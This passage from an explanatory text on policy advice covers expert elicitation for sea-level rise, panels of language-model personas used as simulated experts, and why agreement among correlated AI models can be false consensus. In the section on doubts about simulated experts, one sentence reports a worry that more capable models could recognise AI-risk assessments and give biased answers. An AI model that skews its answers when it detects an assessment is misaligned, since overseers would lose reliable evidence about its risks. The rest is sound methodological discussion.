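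The usual way to check whether the choice of experts matters is to compare panels. With optimised weights, the American experts' median for 2100 at 5°C was 48 cm and the Europeans' was 42 cm. Their 95% estimates were further apart, at 157 and 198 cm. This is reassuring about the choice of individuals, but both groups read the same journals and could share the field's mistakes.

Seed questions raise a different problem, since experts who are good at estimating last decade's ice loss may not be good at estimating it for the next three centuries. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that good calibration data are hard to find for events nobody has observed and processes scientists poorly understand. Cooke's defenders can reply that seed questions test whether experts know the limits of their knowledge, and the shuffling results suggest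 that this skill is more than luck. But the shuffling involved only questions with known answers, so it can't show that the skill extends to forecasts for the year 2300.

The ice-sheet weights were also less stable than the headline result suggests. Removing any single seed question left the combined panel with an acceptable calibration score of 0.29 or higher. But Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi then set optimised weights using each of the 560 possible combinations of 13 of the 16 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one combination, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and his colleagues concluded that such tests support the method but not any particular set of weights.

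### Averages that hide rival theories

Some glaciologists think tall ice cliffs on the Antarctic coast could collapse under their own weight and expose further cliffs behind them, which would speed up the loss of ice. Others doubt it. Suppose half of a panel accepts this theory and expects 120 cm of sea level rise from the ice sheets, while the other half rejects it and expects 20 cm. The average is 70 cm, which nobody expects. A sea wall built for 70 cm would be too low if the first group is right and needlessly expensive if the second is.

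Averaging whole distributions preserves the two peaks, but a table with a median and a range hides them. Publishing the individual answers and the reasons for them solves this problem. Bamber and colleagues asked their experts what was causing the recent loss of ice. For West Antarctica, seven put more weight on natural variability, seven on external causes such as climate change, and eight weighted the two equally. A government can learn more about what further research could resolve from this division than from another decimal place in the median.

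When the disagreement matters to the decision, organisers can ask experts how much the sea would rise under each theory and, separately, how probable it is that the theory is true. These probabilities may be little better than guesses. Some researchers argue that expert knowledge of future sea level fits too many different probability distributions for planners to rely on any one of them. A coastal authority can depend less on these probabilities by building a lower wall now, on foundations strong enough to support a higher one later.

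## Expert elicitation with panels of language models

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months. Regulators consulted several hundred experts over several years for a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants. Few questions that reach a minister justify that much effort. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested whether language models could replace the experts. Repeating the ice-sheet elicitation with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 24 minutes and cost $17. If the estimates were good enough, a department could use this method to estimate hundreds of uncertain quantities and update them whenever the evidence changed.

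### The procedure

Lorenz and Fritz used language models in every role of a Delphi study:

1. They gave five copies of one model different personas. For cybersecurity, these were a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
2. Each copy received the same question and evidence. Without seeing the other answers, it gave an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
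3. A model acting as mediator summarised the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. The summary did not identify the experts or recommend a figure.
4. Each copy read the summary, then revised or confirmed its estimate.
5. The researchers combined the final estimates. They used the mean for most quantities, the median for skewed ones, and Cooke's method with equal weights when the experts gave percentiles.

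Each persona is only a short description, such as a malware analyst who has worked in an antivirus laboratory and reasons from technical details upwards. All five copies of the model have the same training, so a persona can change what a copy emphasises but gives it no knowledge that the others lack.

### Testing estimates that have no known answer

Nobody can observe the probability that a ransomware attack on a regional hospital succeeds, even after one attack has succeeded or failed. Lorenz and Fritz therefore looked for ways a panel could fail. They would reject a panel if it was inaccurate on similar quantities with known values, or if its estimates did not improve with relevant evidence. Sensible reasoning and agreement with human experts counted in a panel's favour, but disagreement with the experts did not rule it out, because they could be wrong.

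To test accuracy, the researchers used AI systems' published scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). They hid one score, showed the panel the others with descriptions of the systems, and asked it to estimate the missing one. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the two frontier models in the study. Errors are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores (GPT-5.1 / Opus 4.1) | Average error (GPT-5.1 / Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the other systems' average |
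|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 / 0.95 | 5.7 / 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 / 0.98 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 / 0.93 | 5.6 / 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels clearly beat simple guessing, but the BountyBench correlations overstate how well they did. That benchmark combines finding security flaws, where no system scored above 12.5%, with exploiting and patching them, where scores were much higher. Guessing the average for each type of task is enough to give a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71. All these tests used one round of estimates and no mediator, so they support the models' first answers but not the rest of the Delphi procedure.

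The estimates did depend on the evidence. When the researchers withheld the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlations fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing near the average of the visible scores would produce negative correlations, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest. Most of the improvement over these results came from naming the AI systems. In one case, a simulated expert placed GPT-4o between a stronger and a weaker system and estimated about 30%. Memory does not explain the accuracy, because the models' errors on Cybench were about three to four times as large when they had to recall the scores without seeing any others.

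Placing a system within a known ranking is easier than estimating something with no close comparison. On CyberGym, the panels made their largest errors when the hidden system had outperformed every system they were shown. Many policy questions require this kind of extrapolation.

The models' ranges did much worse than their central estimates, containing the true score in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as confidence intervals, but an official who reads "plausible range: 30–40%" will probably do so anyway.

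### Comparisons with human panels

The best result against human experts comes from *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Two panels of experts estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malware with help from AI systems at five levels of ability. The panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates were only 5.0 points from Panel A's, while Opus 4.1's were 12.8 points away. But GPT-5.1's estimates must have been at least 11.6 points from Panel B's, so the result would have looked much less impressive against Panel B alone.

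*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates from nine human experts with those from five personas simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The question was how AI would change the risk from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Such differences compound because the risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. Halving every factor except the chance of success would cut the total to an eighth. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times Claude's.

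Ranges that are too narrow can also distort the central estimate. In some of Murray and colleagues' other scenarios, the estimated risk was lower with AI than without it, partly because the model had given a narrow, symmetrical range in place of a baseline that included rare, severe losses. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of costing £1 million and a 10% chance of costing £50 million. The expected cost is £5.9 million, but an estimate that leaves out the rare case would be about £1 million.

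Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, which Fritz co-wrote, with other models. One of these models erred in the opposite direction. The table shows the final median estimates for the most capable AI system.

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts by each attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

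Multiplying the two rows gives about 19 times as many attacks for Opus 4.1 as for GPT-5.1. The same constraints, such as law enforcement, appear in both models' written reasons, so those reasons don't explain the difference. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models' ratings of cybersecurity risks were consistently lower than those of senior human experts. An official can't correct models' estimates by always raising or always lowering them, because the direction of the error depends on the model and the question.

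The models' estimates for the ice sheets also differed from those of human experts. For 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm of sea level rise, compared with 120 mm for the experts. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the experts', while Opus 4.1's was closer. Nobody yet knows whose estimates are better. The original study came out in 2019, so the models may have seen it in training, but they evidently did not just repeat its figures.

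### Personas, base models and mediation

Lorenz and Fritz used the ransomware questions to compare the effect of the persona with the effect of the language model that plays it (the base model). The figures are average differences in percentage points.

| | First round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas on the same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| The same persona on different models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

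The mediator's summary removed most of the difference between personas but left the difference between models almost unchanged. On the malware questions, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" moved the panel's estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. Longer biographies would probably not help much. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that personas made models' opinions considerably more diverse, but that more detailed personas did not increase diversity proportionally.

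People also converge after seeing a summary. On Lorenz and Fritz's measure, the spread among the human ransomware experts fell from 0.73 to 0.55, while it fell from 0.49 to 0.19 for Opus 4.1 and from 0.10 to 0.08 for GPT-5.1. The GPT-5.1 panel agreed far more closely before mediation than the human experts did after it.

Open discussion has a similar effect. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave copies of a DeepSeek model the initial answers of real people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. Among groups in which every person had spoken, 51% of human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of model groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. In a separate test of chat mode, 87% of groups agreed when members could read one another's messages and 31% when they could not. On a reworded puzzle,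 74% of the model groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer.

The spread of the final answers is a poor measure of uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and at differences between base models. Suppose five personas on one model estimate how much of the gas saving from loft insulation will remain after ten years. Their first estimates range from 50% to 70%, and they then settle on 59–61%. A panel on a second model settles on 44–46%. An official who saw only the first panel's final answers would think there was little left to dispute. Even the gap between the two panels may understate the uncertainty, because different models can make the same mistake, as the next section explains.

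### The ransom question

First-round disagreement can also reveal a badly worded question. The ransomware study asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. According to its briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The average across all attacks is therefore 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000, but the human experts had answered with the amount per paying victim. In each model panel, four of the five simulated experts started from about $165,000 and one from about $550,000.

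Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the text a model generates before it gives its answer. Opus 4.1's written reasons did not mention the calculation. The researchers then reworded the question to ask for the amount when a victim pays. In the first round with the new wording, all ten simulated experts gave estimates within 6% of $550,000 for the least capable AI system.

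Most of the simulated experts had arguably read the original question correctly, so the problem was its wording. They later agreed with the human experts, but this is weak evidence of knowledge because the new wording pointed them to the same starting figure.

Mediation had made the problem harder to spot. The one Opus 4.1 expert that started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after the summary showed it was an outlier. The corresponding GPT-5.1 expert kept its estimate and wrote that some of the others might be confusing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. Lorenz and Fritz could also compare the models' answers with human ones, but a ministry using only models would have had little warning except the outlier. Organisers should therefore investigate outliers before the mediator circulates a summary.

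### Rerunning a panel with new evidence

Lorenz and Fritz also added observations from after 2018 to the ice-sheet briefing and ran a new GPT-5.1 panel. Its medians were 11–28% lower than before. For 2300 under high warming, the median fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm.

This shows that a panel can respond to new evidence, which is all the researchers claim. It is much less clear that the estimates should have moved so far. The observations covered only a few years, and for each ice sheet they differed from the earlier trend by 0.1 or 0.2 mm, which was less than the margin of error. That seems weak evidence for lowering a projection for 2300 by a fifth. A department that reruns a panel with new evidence should also rerun it with the old briefing, to see how much the estimates change by chance, and then ask a specialist whether the new evidence justifies the rest of the change.

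### Doubts about simulated experts

At the workshop on AI risk that Jackson and colleagues describe, some participants objected that simulated experts were new and lacked empirical validation. Interest in testing them was also strong, because suitable human experts are scarce and expensive. Malcolm Murray, who led the ransomware study, co-wrote the report, so its warnings come partly from an insider.

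One of these warnings is that it is circular to ask simulated experts about the dangers of AI, since they are themselves examples of the technology being assessed. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models could recognise such assessments and give biased answers. Nothing in the ransomware results shows that this happened, and the objection matters little for questions about ice sheets or insulation.

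The report also warns that the estimates reflect the models' training data. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, examined this by asking 15 models about 885 economic propositions on which leading economists had already voted. Each model chose the economists' most common answer 45–65% of the time, and the models did worse when the economists disagreed. Some of that decline was unavoidable, because the most common answer is a weaker benchmark when votes are split. Individual economists chose the most common answer only 52% of the time.

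The models' reported confidence is more worrying. It averaged 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence dropped noticeably on divisive questions, while Grok 4.1's barely did. Elicitations usually concern questions on which experts disagree, so a department should check whether a model's confidence drops on such questions before choosing it.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) compared six security professionals with older models that imitated them. The models' answers varied less and tended towards the middle of the scale. Six people are too few to establish how much professionals disagree, but Murray and colleagues also found less variation among simulated experts than among human ones. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using models to try out a survey but not to replace the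 experts.

Even accurate simulated experts may carry less authority with policymakers than human ones. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest combining model estimates with human oversight.

### Which safeguards carry over

Seed questions work well for models, which can answer hundreds of them without getting tired. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, asked GPT-4o to estimate the correlations between 2,096 pairs of real variables. The 95% ranges they built from the model's standard deviations contained the true value only 49% of the time. The model gave the same standard deviation, 0.1, in 74% of cases.

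Gong and Castro Fernandez built ranges from the model's token probabilities and used 300 other pairs with known correlations to set the width. These ranges contained the true value 89% of the time. However, for an estimate near zero, the range covers about three-quarters of the scale from −1 to 1, so the correction mostly showed how uninformative the model's estimates were. They say the width needs resetting whenever the model, the prompt or the type of question changes. The answers to seed questions must also be absent from the model's training data.

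The practice of recording experts' reasons also applies to panels of models, and a model's reasoning trace can reveal more than most experts write down. But the record can be incomplete, as it was when Opus 4.1 wrote down its reasons on the ransom question.

Organisers can easily collect private first estimates from models, and they should keep and publish them. Anonymity achieves less, since the Opus 4.1 expert abandoned its ransom figure even though there was no senior colleague to defer to.

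Giving one language model different personas cannot replace the varied training and experience of a panel of experts like the one Bamber and colleagues chose. Using several base models is better, though companies may train them on much of the same text.

For now, model panels seem most useful for preparing a human elicitation. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts to their ransomware study, but only nine accepted, and each was asked for 50 sets of estimates. A model panel could first find ambiguous questions and help identify the few quantities that might change the decision. The experts should then give their first estimates before seeing the models' figures, which could otherwise anchor them.

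## Why agreement among AI models can be false consensus

The usual case for asking several advisors rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group of three or more people votes on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. If every voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the majority is more accurate than any one voter. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100%. An official who consults a model panel (several AI models, or several runs of one model) relies on the same reasoning.

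*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: voters are equally competent and better than chance, they choose between exactly two options, and neither other voters nor any external factor influences them. AI models can easily violate the last condition without communicating. If two of them learned the same false statistic from the same website, they will repeat it separately, and the second answer adds no evidence. The result is false consensus, agreement that reflects shared errors or sources rather than independent confirmation.

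### Five models that agree

Suppose an official asks five models whether a grant programme will meet its target, and all five give the answer yes. Each model is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and the official had no reason beforehand to favour either answer.

If five models are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all five are right with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.328, and all five are wrong with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. When they all agree, they are therefore right with probability 0.328 / (0.328 + 0.00032), or 99.9%.

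Now suppose that with probability 0.39 all five models share one answer, which is right 80% of the time, and that they otherwise answer independently. Each model is still right 80% of the time, so testing them one by one would not distinguish this case from full independence. But the models can now be unanimous either because they share an answer or because their independent answers happen to match.

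| | All five right | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| They share one answer | 0.39 × 0.8 = 0.312 | 0.39 × 0.2 = 0.078 |
| They answer independently | 0.61 × 0.328 = 0.200 | 0.61 × 0.00032 = 0.0002 |
| Total | 0.512 | 0.078 |

The unanimous answer is right with probability 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.078), or about 87%, so the chance of error has risen from one in a thousand to about 13%.

Unanimity in a larger panel would be even less reassuring. A unanimous answer from nine such models is right 83% of the time, and one from twenty is right 80% of the time, no better than asking one model. Twenty models answering independently would hardly ever all agree, so a unanimous panel of twenty has almost certainly shared an answer.

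The result also depends on the even starting odds. If only one programme in ten meets its target, the chance of success is still 99% after a unanimous yes from five independent models, but only 42% after a unanimous yes from the five models that sometimes share an answer.

### Error correlation and effective votes

Error correlation measures how much models tend to get the same questions wrong, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Suppose two models each get 40 of 200 test questions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 8 questions. If they are both wrong on 20, the correlation is (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.375. In the example of the five models, the error correlation equals the probability that they share an answer, 0.39.

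The effective number of votes is the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the correlated panel. For *k* models with a mean error correlation of *r*, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *k* independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by *k*, but when votes are correlated, the divisor falls to the number the formula gives. Five models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 5 / 2.56, or about 1.95, independent votes. At that correlation, adding models can never raise the total above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of only 0.1, which is worth about ten independent voters.

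This number describes how much the votes vary, but it does not determine how often they are right. When two independent models that are each right 80% of the time agree, their shared answer is right 94% of the time. The five correlated models are worth almost two votes, but their unanimous answer is right only 87% of the time.

Whether adding more models can correct a majority's errors depends on how those errors cluster. *Odds Law* proves that if shared causes never push the models' accuracy on a question below 50%, the majority answer becomes almost certain to be right as models are added, and correlation only slows this down. But if a shared cause makes most models wrong on some questions, adding similar models will never correct those answers.

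### Tests of model panels

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The right answer was the most common one among 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. Independent models of the same accuracy would have been right on more than 99.9% of the pairs they agreed on unanimously.

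A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent models with the same strengths and weaknesses would have reached about 94%. Differences in difficulty between pairs accounted for only 7–14% of the shortfall when Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. The true share could be larger, because the pairs that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

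Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Rewording the question made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, which reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 votes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on a subject closer to government work, using 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but counting votes could not show which model was right.

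The vote still beat eleven of the fifteen models. A department that did not know which model was good at Colombian law would therefore have done better by polling all of them than by picking one at random, and better still by testing them first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, covers more than 350 models. On a public leaderboard with 71 of them, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched one-third of the time. Almost every pair of models exceeded that rate, though it is a weak baseline because some wrong options would tempt anyone.

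Policy questions often require numerical estimates, and averaging different models' estimates does little good if they err in the same direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or 0.64–0.67 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. If the errors had been independent, averaging should have shrunk them almost fourfold, but the models' average was about as biased as a single model.

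### Questions that every model gets wrong

A panel can also fail because no member has the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) counts how often this happened in pools of up to 67 models.

| Type of question | Questions every model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, free response | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |
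| The same science questions, multiple choice | None |

No method of voting or choosing between models could have exceeded 94.8% on the mathematics questions. The counts are small, so the percentages are rough. For programming, the 95% range is about 3% to 18%.

The last two rows matter most for policy advice. When a question has four options, a model that does not know the answer will sometimes guess correctly, and in a large pool at least one probably will. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide how often models lack the answer altogether, and ministers seldom ask multiple-choice questions.

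These figures include questions on which the models gave different wrong answers. An official who saw those answers side by side would at least know that something was wrong. In an older test, reported in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong. They usually split between several wrong options, but on some of these questions all 37 chose the same one.

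Chen also shows that the error correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to determine how often all the models fail on the same question. Suppose three models each get 50 of 100 questions wrong. In one panel, all three are wrong on 25 questions, and exactly one is wrong on each of the other 75. In another, all three are right on 25 questions, and exactly two are wrong on each of the other 75. If the errors are spread evenly among the models, any two models in either panel are both wrong on 25 questions, as expected if their errors were independent. The error correlation is therefore zero in both panels, even though all three models fail together only in the first.

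On the mathematics questions, a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted that all the AI models would fail together 2.1% of the time, less than half the actual rate. A ministry that tests a panel of AI models should therefore also count the questions that they all get wrong.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common online can end up in all of them. Developers also use similar methods to train models to give answers that people rate highly, which may lead the models to favour the same plausible replies. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) examined science questions that four models from different developers had all answered wrongly in the same way, and found that the cause was often a shared convention. For example, every model gave a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit.

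Models may also agree because developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs, which can pass on its mistakes along with its skills. Outsiders often cannot tell when this has happened. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

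Models from the same company, of the same design or of similar size shared more errors in that study. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because good models fail mainly on questions that are very hard or badly written. In the Colombian test, some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and one had a misprinted answer option. Shared errors on such questions are weak evidence that the models are alike. But flawed questions do not explain all the shared errors, because in the study of numerical estimates, removing answers that looked doubtful changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

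Choosing models from different companies protects against shared errors less than an official might hope. Each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared pairs of open-weight models (whose developers publish the trained parameters) as judges of whether claims were true. With one method of reading the models' internal signals, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted was almost the same, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With a second method, that share was slightly higher for models from different families.

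The formula they use for two models explains why. If both have an error rate of *p* and their error correlation is *r*, the probability that both are wrong is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong at once about 10% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 cuts that rate to 8%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that are each wrong only 15% of the time cuts it to 7%. An official who replaces a good model with a worse one for the sake of variety may therefore gain nothing.

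Models can also agree because they have read the same document. The models in the Colombian test had no internet access, but an AI policy advisor will usually search for evidence. If five models had read the false American intelligence report that Lillis and Cohen described in 2026, all five would probably have repeated its claim about the Chinese ship's cargo. An advisor should still use retrieval, because it can correct mistakes that models share from training. But when the models rely on the same document, their agreement is only as reliable as that document, so the advisor has to count sources as well as models.

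Models that read one another's answers can persuade each other, as they did in the mediated panels of the previous section. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments in which a simulated consensus among peers led models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly alone. This happened less often when a single peer argued for the right answer.

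### When agreement is still useful

Liu's own results are the best evidence for model panels. Four models from different developers each answered questions once, without seeing the others' work. The table compares how accurate their most common answer was overall with how accurate it was when all four agreed. It also includes Kohli's nine models.

| Test | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when unanimous |
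|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 models) | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Pairs of sentences (9 models) | 72.0% | 90.9% |
| Graduate science (4 models) | 36.9% | 76.9% |
| General knowledge (4 models) | 45.8% | 70.2% |

In every test, unanimous answers were more reliable than the rest. When Kohli's models disagreed at all, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Agreement can therefore show which answers are more reliable, even though it makes them seem much more reliable than they are.

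Unanimous answers deserve more trust in some subjects than in others. In mathematics, models that are wrong tend to give different wrong answers, so models that agree are usually right. On the general knowledge test, all four models gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of the questions. The low scores in the last two rows are a little odd, because one of Liu's four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 63% on a sample of the same science questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). If the models had performed normally, their unanimous answers might have been right more often.

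It also matters whether the agreement comes from several models or from one model answering repeatedly. The table shows the average error correlations Liu measured and the value of four answers according to the formula.

| Where the answers come from | Error correlation | Effective votes from four answers |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked repeatedly | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| Models of different sizes from one family | 0.52 | 1.6 |
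| Models from different families | 0.47 | 1.7 |

Ding's main experiment shows that one model's agreement with itself can mislead. Students asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each science question 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the most common answer was still wrong 48% of the time. In a follow-up test, shuffling the order of the options changed many answers, so some of the agreement reflected an option's position in the list.

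Staff should use agreement among models to decide which claims to check first. If they can check only ten of the fifty claims in a brief, they should start with those on which the models disagree. They should also check a few unanimous claims at random, because checking only the disputed ones would miss errors that all the models share.

### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all these results come from questions with known answers, because calculating an error correlation requires knowing which answers are wrong. Much policy advice concerns outcomes that are years away, and the correlation between models' errors on those questions could be higher or lower.

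In *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek gave daily advice on whether to buy or sell 24 American stocks, when the outcomes were still unknown. In a calm market, when all three gave advice on the same stock, all three recommended buying 97% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models counted for about as much as 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an estimated 64.9% for independent models.

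The correlation is so high because models that nearly always give the same answer will be right and wrong together. Zhang studied one market, mostly technology stocks, over nine months, using a trading system he runs himself. Even so, the result shows that when a panel agrees on almost everything, its agreement cannot be used to rank stronger claims above weaker ones. A panel that endorsed almost every proposal a department sent it would have the same problem.

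Gorbett and colleagues developed a partial check for shared mistakes that needs no answer key. It involves asking each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "the grants will cut gas use by more than 4%" and "the grants will cut gas use by 4% or less". Exactly one is true, so two models that accept both claims share a mistake. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. Half the claims in the test were false by design, so these rates would not apply to an ordinary brief. The check also misses mistakes when models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

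Too little disagreement is another warning sign of false consensus. Five independent models that are each right 80% of the time would be unanimous on only 33% of questions, while the five that sometimes share an answer would be unanimous on 59%. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall in disagreement a "dissent deficit". Easy questions also produce unanimity, so organisers have to account for difficulty before they attribute unanimity to shared errors.

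Disagreement is normal in a good panel. If twenty independent advisors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisors will dissent 61% of the time. An official who rejects a panel because it is split may be rejecting one that is more trustworthy than a unanimous panel.

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer. Whether insulation grants should go first to the poorest households or the draughtiest homes depends on what the government values. If five models agree about that, they may have been trained to favour similar answers, and Sasahara and colleagues warn that treating such a question as settled can hide legitimate disagreement.

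### Climate models with shared ancestors

Climate scientists faced the same problem before language models existed. The IPCC draws on dozens of climate models from research centres around the world, but many share code. For example, Norway's NorESM is based on an American model, and Australia's ACCESS uses the British Met Office's atmosphere model. Even models with no code in common may use similar simplifications for processes such as cloud formation, which are too small to simulate directly. Giving each model equal weight therefore overstates the evidence.

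In 2013 the IPCC used its judgement to allow for this kind of weakness. It took the range covering the middle 90% of climate models' projections of warming by the end of the century and called it only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%.

Several of the new models considered in the Sixth Assessment, in 2021, warmed too fast. Across the new models, estimates of the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide ran from 1.8 to 5.6°C. Two of the estimates above 5°C came from the British models HadGEM3 and UKESM1, but UKESM1 was built on HadGEM3, so they hardly counted as separate findings. Other evidence, including observed warming, past climates and the physics of clouds, pointed to about 3°C, with a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

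The IPCC kept the hot models but did not simply average them with the rest. For global temperature, it combined the models' projections with observations of past warming and its own assessment of how sensitive the climate is. For many regional effects, it reported what the models showed at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when each model reached it. A model that warmed too quickly could still provide useful information about rainfall in a world 2°C warmer.

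An AI panel's organisers can follow this example by weighting each model according to its past accuracy and outside evidence, separately for each kind of question. A model that always underestimates costs may still be the best at finding relevant studies. The ancestry of AI models is harder to trace than that of climate models, because climate scientists publish detailed descriptions of how they built their models, while AI companies disclose much less about their training data.

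### How to report agreement

An official can conclude very little from being told that "five AI models agree." The IPCC, by contrast, uses "agreement" to mean acceptance by the scientific community. The advisor should name each model and its version, say whether any answers came from repeated runs of the same model, and list the sources the models have in common.

The advisor should also report the answers each model gave before seeing the others', any later changes, and any dissent, with the reasons for it. If one model warns of a serious danger, Sasahara and colleagues advise keeping that warning visible even when the panel presents a single answer.

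The last item is the estimated error correlation and the questions used to estimate it. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 test questions, so a department can get a usable figure without a huge test. If the department has no estimate, the advisor should write that the correlation is unknown rather than assume it is zero. In most of the tests above that had right and wrong answers, the average correlation between different models was between about 0.25 and 0.55. At those values, five models are worth roughly 1.5 to 2.5 independent votes.

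When the advisor needs a probability, it can use the panel's track record, as it would for a single model. If 52 of the panel's last 60 unanimous answers to similar questions were right, the next one has about an 87% chance of being right, even if Condorcet's theorem would give 99.9%.

For the loft insulation grants, a report on a panel of five models could read:

> Three of the five models (names and versions attached) separately predicted a saving of more than 4%. A fourth changed its answer to match after it was given the others' reasons. The fifth still does not predict this, because the pilot's homes were draughtier than most. All five used the same meter readings. On 200 earlier questions, the correlation between their errors was about 0.4, so the panel is equivalent to about two independent votes.

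An official who reads this can see that meter readings from other homes would be worth more than the opinions of further models.

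## What an AI advisor's brief should contain

A minister will read a one-page summary of the insulation grants rather than the ten documents behind it. That page has to leave out most of the evidence, and when a language model writes it, the model often omits the qualifications too.

### What models lose when they summarise

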